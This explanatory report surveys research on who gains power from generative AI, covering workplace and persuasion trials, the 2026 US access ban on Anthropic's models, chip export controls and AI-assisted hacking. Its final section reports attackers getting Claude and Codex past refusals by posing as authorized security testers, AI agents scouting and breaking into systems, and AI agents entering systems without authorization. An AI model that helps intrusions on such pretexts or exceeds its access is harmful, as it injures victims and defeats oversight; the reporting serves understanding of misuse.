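*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved how customer-service agents dealt with customers but not how often they solved the problem. AI also disrupted the work of the best agents. The gap between strong and weak workers can therefore narrow partly because the strong ones do worse.

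### Studies in which stronger users gained most

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI on a much broader task, running a small business. They recruited 640 business owners in Kenya and gave about half of them free access through WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4. The others got a standard business guide.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while the others did about 15 percent better. With these changes, a strong business that started out earning twice as much as a weak one would end up earning about 2.6 times as much. The evidence is weaker for the gain than for the loss, because the gain's margin of error includes zero.

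In 2024 the researchers thought weaker owners did badly because they asked about harder problems. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise more, which reduced their margins. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

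*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a general explanation for why these trials differ. AI narrowed gaps when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or when they could rely on its output. It widened gaps or did harm when users had to decide for themselves what to accept. In one trial with management consultants, AI narrowed gaps on tasks the model could do well, but on a task beyond its ability, consultants with AI were less likely to find the right answer than those without.

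Better models will give fewer bad answers, so part of this problem may be temporary, but a trial of 515 fast-growing startups suggests that users would still differ in what they do with good answers. In the trial, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026, *Mapping AI into Production*) gave some of the startups information about how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average probably overstates what a typical startup gained. Because the treatment was information rather than a better model, the results suggest that firms with similar access to AI can get very different results from it.

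Other, weaker evidence also suggests that stronger users gain more from AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial in which a chatbot and a human agent handled different stages of each sale. Skilled agents gained much more from the chatbot than unskilled ones, but only 40 agents took part.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, includes two studies of whole firms. One estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent in Europe and the United States between 2019 and 2024, with most of the gain in large firms. The other finds that between 2010 and 2020, AI made Chinese industries more concentrated, while cloud computing made them less so. Firms in these studies chose whether to adopt AI, and much of the period studied came before chatbots. Even so, the studies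 address whether small organizations catch up with large ones more directly than any trial of individual workers does.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could replace hands-on training. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked for eight weeks on tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

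Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five people without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Chance could easily produce this difference, but so few people succeeded that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without.

People with AI did get further through the individual steps. On the cell-growing task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6.

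Some obstacles were physical skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also made mistakes that novices could not easily spot, such as recommending the wrong materials.

The trial is a weak guide to what novices could do with today's AI. It took place between June and August 2025, and participants got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer mistakes and explain procedures better, so the trial may understate what current AI can teach. It may also overstate what a person could achieve alone, because Hong and colleagues gave everyone an equipped laboratory and used models without their usual safety filters. A novice working elsewhere would have neither.

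### AI against expert persuaders

AI has done much better in contests held entirely in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

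| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
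| AI | Written instructions | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

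In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

Even a small charity could afford the AI. It wrote fewer than 2,000 words in a typical conversation, which costs perhaps a few pence. The fundraisers received £140 an hour, or about £23 for ten minutes. Getting people to take part is more expensive. If a campaign had to pay members of the public £12 an hour for their time, a 14-minute conversation would cost £2.80, and a million of them would cost £2.8 million. Political parties, large companies and governments have that much money or an existing audience, while most small groups have neither.

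The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Lasting influence may therefore require repeated conversations, which would give an advantage to companies whose chatbots people already use every week.

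Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could either help grassroots campaigns or strengthen those who already have the most resources. They add that even if both sides of a dispute used the same AI, its supplier could influence the result by deciding which positions the model can be used to argue for. Their experiments do not show what happens when people hear from equally capable AI systems on both sides.

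### From code to software that people use

Software is the best field for comparing people's output with its results, because developers adopted AI early and keep detailed records. Users find it hard to judge from experience even how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. Quartz (2026) reports that METR later found some signs of a speed-up with newer tools but considered this evidence unreliable.

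*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before accepting. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as the comparison group.

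Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level, but some of that increase had other causes. The main estimate by He et al. is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Junior and senior engineers gained by similar amounts, so AI did not clearly narrow the gap between them. This was not a randomized trial, and other firms might gain less because this company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use.

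The extra code gave each reviewer about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 percent as AI reviewers took over. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues could not measure what the additional code was worth.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code reached users, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives developers' output after they adopted all three kinds of tool studied, up to agents that work on their own.

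| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work still needed at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose both start at 1 and matter equally. The standard formula for output at one stage is then:

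output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI output raises the result by 21 percent, and making it infinite raises the result by only 26 percent, because people still have to check and finish the work. If later AI systems could do the checking too, this limit would no longer apply.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be of poor quality, or people may not have found them yet. The study does not cover software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

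Time savings in ordinary jobs have been modest so far. A 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, described in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), found that people who used chatbots saved about 2.8 percent of their working hours.

### Why a gain on a task is not a gain in power

Most of these trials compare people who have AI with people who do not, but in a real contest both sides can usually get it. Suppose two firms compete for a contract, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort. If they start equal and AI triples the effort of one, its chance rises from 50 to 75 percent. If AI triples the effort of both, each firm's chance stays at 50 percent, though the customer may get a much better proposal.

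A smaller actor can gain proportionally more from AI and remain weak. Suppose two firms compete, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort. If the small firm puts in 1 unit of effort and the large one 9, the small firm has a 10 percent chance of winning. If AI triples the small firm's effort to 3 and doubles the large firm's to 18, the small firm's chance rises to 14 percent (3 divided by 21).

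AI can make workers better at their jobs and still give them less power over their employer. In the 2023 customer-support study, new agents improved, but the employer controlled the assistant and the conversations it was trained on. Once beginners could work almost as well as experienced staff, the employer depended less on its best agents.

Other sources of power remain scarce even when AI is widely available. A rival with the same model would not have had the support company's record of its best agents' conversations. A developer can use AI to release an app in a weekend and still have no way to reach customers. Legal authority is even harder to replace, because AI can help a small company prepare a new drug application, but only a regulator can approve it. A small country's diplomats could use AI to prepare for trade talks as thoroughly as their American counterparts, but they would still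 have a much smaller market to offer or withhold.

How much capital people need depends on how they use AI. The adviser in Kenya cost a few dollars per owner. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool reached $856 per developer a month, about two and a half times the monthly profit of a business near the top of the Kenyan sample. AI can also reduce the need for capital. In Kim, Kim and Koning's trial, the startups that learned how others used AI wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment than the comparison group. If that result holds more widely, new firms could grow with less outside investment, which would weaken one advantage of established companies.

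Some gains also disappear when access ends. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 69 young people learning to program. Those with an AI assistant did far better during the lessons but no better on a test without it immediately afterwards. In an orthopaedics trial, by contrast, people who had studied with ChatGPT did better on an exam they took without it. Whether users learn from AI or only rely on it affects how much power its supplier has over them. A ministry that replaced its experts with a foreign company's model might become more capable, but it would also be easier to coerce.

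## Disputes of 2025 and 2026 over who controls access to frontier AI

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny its two newest models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone that day. Customers abroad regained access 19 days later, and their own governments had no part in either decision. Other disputes of 2025 and 2026 concerned how an army may use a company's AI and who may buy the chips that run it.

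### The June 2026 access ban

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders repair their systems and attackers break into them. In early April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). It added about 150 organizations in June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among their home countries. A week after this expansion, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the public.

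| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to the new organizations. An executive order asks companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release, but does not require it |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet at Evian in France and discuss access for "trusted partners" |
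| 26 June | Anthropic says the government has let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and agencies. OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government feared that people could "jailbreak" Fable 5, that is, trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported a way to do this, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity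 executives and experts asked the Commerce Department to lift the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

A ban on access by foreign nationals ended up cutting off everyone because it also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many people use a model through another company's software. Anthropic would have had to know these users' nationalities too.

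Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the order also applied to people from allied countries.

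It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable receives answers, not the model's parameters, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a similar model, as Anthropic has often warned. But the rules do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from such a program. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein's essay *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is more sympathetic to the government, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. A company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the order. Anthropic had complied at once, so the ban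 took effect without court approval.

### How allies responded and how the ban ended

Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, as Shamir (2026) recounts in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. At Evian, President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off their customers overnight. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said democracies needed unrestricted access to protect their critical infrastructure. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports both remarks and Washington's rejection of a request for a bilateral exemption.

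Diplomats also raised the "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The partners could be countries or companies, according to a source quoted in The Jerusalem Post (2026), so a foreign bank might have had access that its own government lacked. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but the G7 leaders agreed to nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

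Anthropic and the American government settled the matter between themselves. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, so that they could test them for weaknesses, and to have teams of its researchers work on the government's priorities. It also promised to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic had resisted earlier requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, so the government ordered the withdrawal, and it gained closer cooperation from the company afterwards.

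The government also had reasons to settle. Shamir argues that keeping the ban would have been like telling Anthropic to stop developing models, because foreign nationals do much of that work. Foreign governments benefited from this pressure on the government without applying any themselves. The EU had obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation but lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

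OpenAI accepted limits on the release of GPT-5.6 Sol without a formal order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said it was starting with a few partners at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organizations, all approved by the government. Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe the same event as the government barring a public release. OpenAI may have seen little difference between a request and an order after Anthropic had been unable to sell its best models to anyone for two weeks.

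The US government prevailed over both companies and over its allies, which makes June the clearest case for state control. But it could control only systems hosted by American companies, not open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Shamir also expected the ban to do Europe little economic harm in the short run, because GPT-5.5 was still available and open models were only months behind. A longer ban would have done more damage, especially if those alternatives had fallen further behind.

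The US government may not need another complete ban. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the order points towards a system that gives different countries different versions of the same American models. Surveys would then show AI use spreading worldwide, even though the most useful capabilities stayed with the United States and a few partners.

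### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government, the Defense Department, when the June order arrived. The department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Talks with Anthropic over terms of use later broke down. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic ruled out autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

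In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for contractors with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, calling the designation illegal retaliation. According to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026), a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, but a separate judge had blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude. On 2 July, Chatham House described the case as a continuing legal battle.

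The Pentagon argued that a private company cannot dictate how the government uses technology in a security emergency. This argument has some merit, because voters cannot remove a company's executives. But the two uses Anthropic refused could also help a government control its own population. If a government can punish any supplier that sets limits, only the law restrains it, and the law may cover little of what AI makes possible.

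The government kept using Anthropic's models during the dispute, and it needed them too much to drop the company easily. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon made the designation. He interprets the designation as an attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries.

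But it can change the terms for the whole industry. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some experts saw the directive as a response to the lawsuit. Because the Pentagon has several suppliers, a company that insists on limits risks losing the work to one that does not. The suppliers could keep a limit in place only if they all refused to drop it, and they compete for the same contracts.

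By July, Anthropic had kept its two limits, which is more than most contractors could do against the Pentagon, but the designation still stood. The dispute is evidence that companies have real but narrow power, since a company could refuse to supply something but could not stop its government from looking elsewhere.

The order in June also showed how vulnerable such a company is to its own government. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might turn its models off again, could hinder the sale. This vulnerability weakens the idea, associated with Bremmer, that technology companies are sovereign powers.

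### Chip export controls on China

The United States restricted the chips that train and run AI models before it restricted the models themselves. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that the decision got "remarkably little media attention" because hardly anyone outside the field was thinking about AI before ChatGPT came out at the end of November.

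The controls have changed repeatedly since then. Nvidia designed slower chips that met the limits, including the H800, and the government banned those in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the even weaker H20. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 but agreed in July to allow sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from them. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing speed, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

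In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to many of them. It put most of western Europe in the first tier and much of eastern Europe in the second, so EU members did not have equal access. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took full effect, saying it stifled American innovation. The rule would also have created an export category for model parameters, which might have given Commerce a stronger legal basis in June 2026.

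The controls have probably left China with much less compute, since Huawei cannot replace Nvidia's chips, and smuggling and foreign data centres cover only part of the shortage. But Chinese companies also have less capital than American ones, so the controls cannot explain the whole gap in compute.

The export controls' effect on Chinese models is smaller and harder to measure. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes training the model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed these chips to satisfy the first version of the controls, so supporters can fairly argue that DeepSeek's success partly reflects a gap in the rules. In its report on the later V3.2 model (2025), DeepSeek attributes that model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than the leading closed models.

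Smuggling helps explain why a shortage of chips does not stop Chinese developers from releasing good models. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, enough to fill more than 300 clusters of the size DeepSeek described. Frontier training now needs far larger clusters than that, but poorly enforced controls still leave enough chips for some ambitious projects. The controls are more effective at limiting how many experiments a country's researchers can run and how many users its companies can serve.

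Distillation further reduces the effect of the controls by removing about half of the 13-month lead that the Institute for Progress attributes to American compute. The controls therefore seem to have slowed Chinese developers by months rather than years, though nobody can observe what those developers would have built with unlimited chips.

No side got everything it wanted. Washington kept its lead in compute but reversed its policy several times. Nvidia regained permission to sell some chips but had to share the revenue. After Washington allowed sales of the H20, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it because it wanted them to support domestic suppliers. Two governments were deciding what one company could sell, which is more a sign of bipolar state control than of company power. Chinese companies' open-weight models did the most to disperse power, because other countries can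 run them without permission from Washington or Beijing.

### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its first visible result came on 4 October, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026).

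The companies did better under the accord than they had in June, because they can largely interpret for themselves the duties they accepted. But the government can still send another letter like the one Anthropic received. The accord also gives foreign customers no rights and does nothing to spread access.

Four days before the signing, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes the plan. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments agreed to talk, with the next exchange due by November, but neither accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

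Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, this time with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Gideon Rachman judges in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that they agreed on nothing significant. An incident channel could still help in a crisis, when each government needs to know whether a cyberattack was deliberate. So far, who takes part in the talks matters more for the distribution of power than what the talks have produced. The United States and China have begun to treat the most advanced AI as a matter for the two of them, as the Cold War superpowers did with nuclear weapons.

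### What middle powers have tried

After June, middle powers had stronger reasons to build their own AI. At the G7, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said that the main question for countries other than the United States was control of their AI supply chain. Aidan Gomez, head of Canada's Cohere, warned that relying on a few American companies harmed allies' economic resilience and sovereignty. Both companies sell alternatives to American AI and stood to gain from these arguments, but the shutdown had just given their customers a reason to take them seriously.

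Money is the largest obstacle to a sovereign frontier model. Shamir notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and at the time its models were still behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission has proposed very large computing centres called AI gigafactories, and laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, but it has scaled down the gigafactory plans and repeatedly delayed its Cloud and AI Development Act. European models can still be useful as a fallback for government offices if American services disappear, and this would cost much less than matching the frontier.

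Countries could share the cost. Shamir suggests following the example of the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European governments bought together, and points to the merger of Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha as an early step. But that merger is between companies, not governments, and neither company had a frontier model. A joint government project would have to settle where the data centres go, who may use the model first and who can switch it off. A country that gave up control to its partners would still depend on other countries, but it would lose access only if several of them agreed.

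Attracting data centres is the approach that has progressed furthest, because foreign companies pay for much of it. Shamir argues that Europe could gain leverage by hosting them, since American developers are so short of compute. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. But a reader commenting on his essay pointed out that the June order applied to Anthropic as an American company, so it would have had the same force if all its servers had been in Europe.

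Investment in Latin America raises a similar doubt. Infobae (2026) reports more than $82 billion of operating or planned cloud computing facilities in Mexico and over $80 billion of promised data-centre investment in Brazil, about half of it from the Chinese company ByteDance. The article compares this with the neocolonial manufacturing of earlier periods, in which foreign investors paid for factories and kept control of the technology. It predicts that middle powers will have to choose between American and Chinese systems, with less room for independence than non-aligned countries had in the Cold War.

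Supply-chain leverage could be much stronger, as China showed with rare earths in 2025. But accounts of the Evian summit describe America's allies asking for access, not threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or memory. Because these allies rely on American military protection, threatening Washington could harm them more than losing Fable for a few weeks.

Rachman doubts the middle powers' project can succeed. He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The events of June support his point about dependence. His pessimism is less convincing for countries that mainly want to use AI well, since they can switch among American services and keep open models as a reserve. It is most convincing for countries that hope to become poles. A pole must be able to refuse a demand from Washington or Beijing, and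 in June these countries' leaders could only ask Washington to reverse its decision.

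## Cases of individuals and small groups extending their reach with AI

In 2025 and 2026, hackers working alone or in small groups used AI to break into dozens or even hundreds of organizations, and one engineer used it to rewrite half a million lines of code in 11 days. These cases are some of the best evidence that AI lets individuals do what once took a team, because these people, unlike participants in controlled trials, pursued their own goals against real obstacles. But states have used the same systems, and many of the hackers have gained little from their break-ins.

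### A state-backed espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

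The group's members chose the targets and got Claude to help by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained, while people approved the important steps. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of work, one person could supervise 24 such operations at once.

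In this case, AI strengthened a state. GTG-1002 already had money and organization, and it seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, which a lone hacker could not do. But it mostly used hacking tools that anyone can download, and Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale.

Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's mistakes were one obstacle, since it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic is the only source for the case. It could see only what the group did with Claude, and it published no technical evidence that outsiders could use to check its attribution.

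### Hackers working alone or in small groups

Criminals with little skill were using AI too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described one who could barely program but sold ransomware that AI had written.

Early in 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into firewalls, the devices that guard an organization's network, in more than 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but not fix them when they failed. They used at least two AI services to write software and plan attacks. The break-ins worked where administrators had left a firewall's control page open to the internet with a weak password and no second login check.

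Hackers did not need AI to exploit weak passwords on a huge scale. In 2016 three young Americans built Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that peaked at about 600,000 devices. AI probably helped the firewall attacker more after getting inside a network, because every organization's internal network is different. In one case the attacker gave an AI service the layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan to get further into it.

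SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes another hacker, almost a beginner, who gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex lists of addresses with vague instructions such as "recon this". The AI worked out which machines he could reach, wrote the code to break in and estimated what the stolen files were worth. When it refused, he usually got around the refusal by claiming that he was running an authorized test. He had put his tools on a hacked server, and its owner gave his files, including records of more than 1,000 AI sessions, to the malware research group OALABS.

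In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist launched cyberattacks on European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level hacker into a serious threat. But the activist also built scanning software and managed a team of AI agents, which suggests some technical ability. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse and concluded that high-risk users now stood out by how they organized AI agents and tools, not by their technical skill. Organizing agents well is also a skill, so equal access to a model would still not make everyone equally dangerous.

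In a campaign that began on 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack e-commerce websites, giving them fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*. Successful attacks typically took about 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland of the cybersecurity firm NorForge estimated the total cost at $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in and $4 per attempt.

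In Mexico, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit found that the attacker took hundreds of millions of citizens' records, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'*. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but at a water utility, Claude identified the systems that control such equipment as a valuable target and looked for a way in. The attempt failed at a login screen, according to OODA Loop's *AI driven cyberattack on Mexico couldn't breach OT systems*.

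OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had entered other organizations' systems without authorization, so some power may shift from humans to AI systems.

### What the attackers gained

| Attacker | Break-ins | Known gain | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | A handful of about 30 targets | Information, and access for other teams | Anthropic only |
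| Firewall attacker | More than 600 devices | Several organizations' password databases | AWS, from files on the attacker's server |
| Attacker in Mexico | At least nine government bodies | Citizens' records | Gambit, and Dragos for the water utility |
| Near-beginner | At least 14 companies | No sign of any income | OALABS, from his AI sessions |
| French-speaking activist | At least 14 of 42 targets | Personal data on political opponents | Anthropic only |
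| Chinese-speaking hacker | More than 100 of over 1,200 companies' websites | Unknown | NorForge, Reuters and some victims |

A break-in can gain the attacker very little. SharkNinja, a home appliance maker hit in the September campaign, said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. The near-beginner got into a machine linked to about $4 million in bitcoin but could not take the coins because the file with the keys was encrypted.

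Even organized extortion can involve small sums. Korean police accuse seven people of using generative AI to hack about 90 organizations and steal 8.2 million records, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The group demanded a total of $272,000 from 38 victims, an average of about $7,000 each. It also had to recruit people to phone employees and press them to pay.

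Anthropic argues that AI has given criminals and states the same capabilities, so that they now differ mainly in intent. They also differ in how they can use what they steal. A Russian-speaking group that the company links to state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, about half as many as the activist. It stole a software kit for a drone's vision system, which could help Russia in its war against Ukraine. The activist used stolen data to build a service where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. This could intimidate opponents and harm many people, but it doesn't make the activist a pole in a multipolar world.

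States also had an advantage in spreading propaganda. Among the influence operations Anthropic studied, those backed by state media reached the widest real audiences. A French advertising company used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic examined attracted little attention. A Russian-backed operation in the Central African Republic broadcast its AI-written material on FM radio every day.

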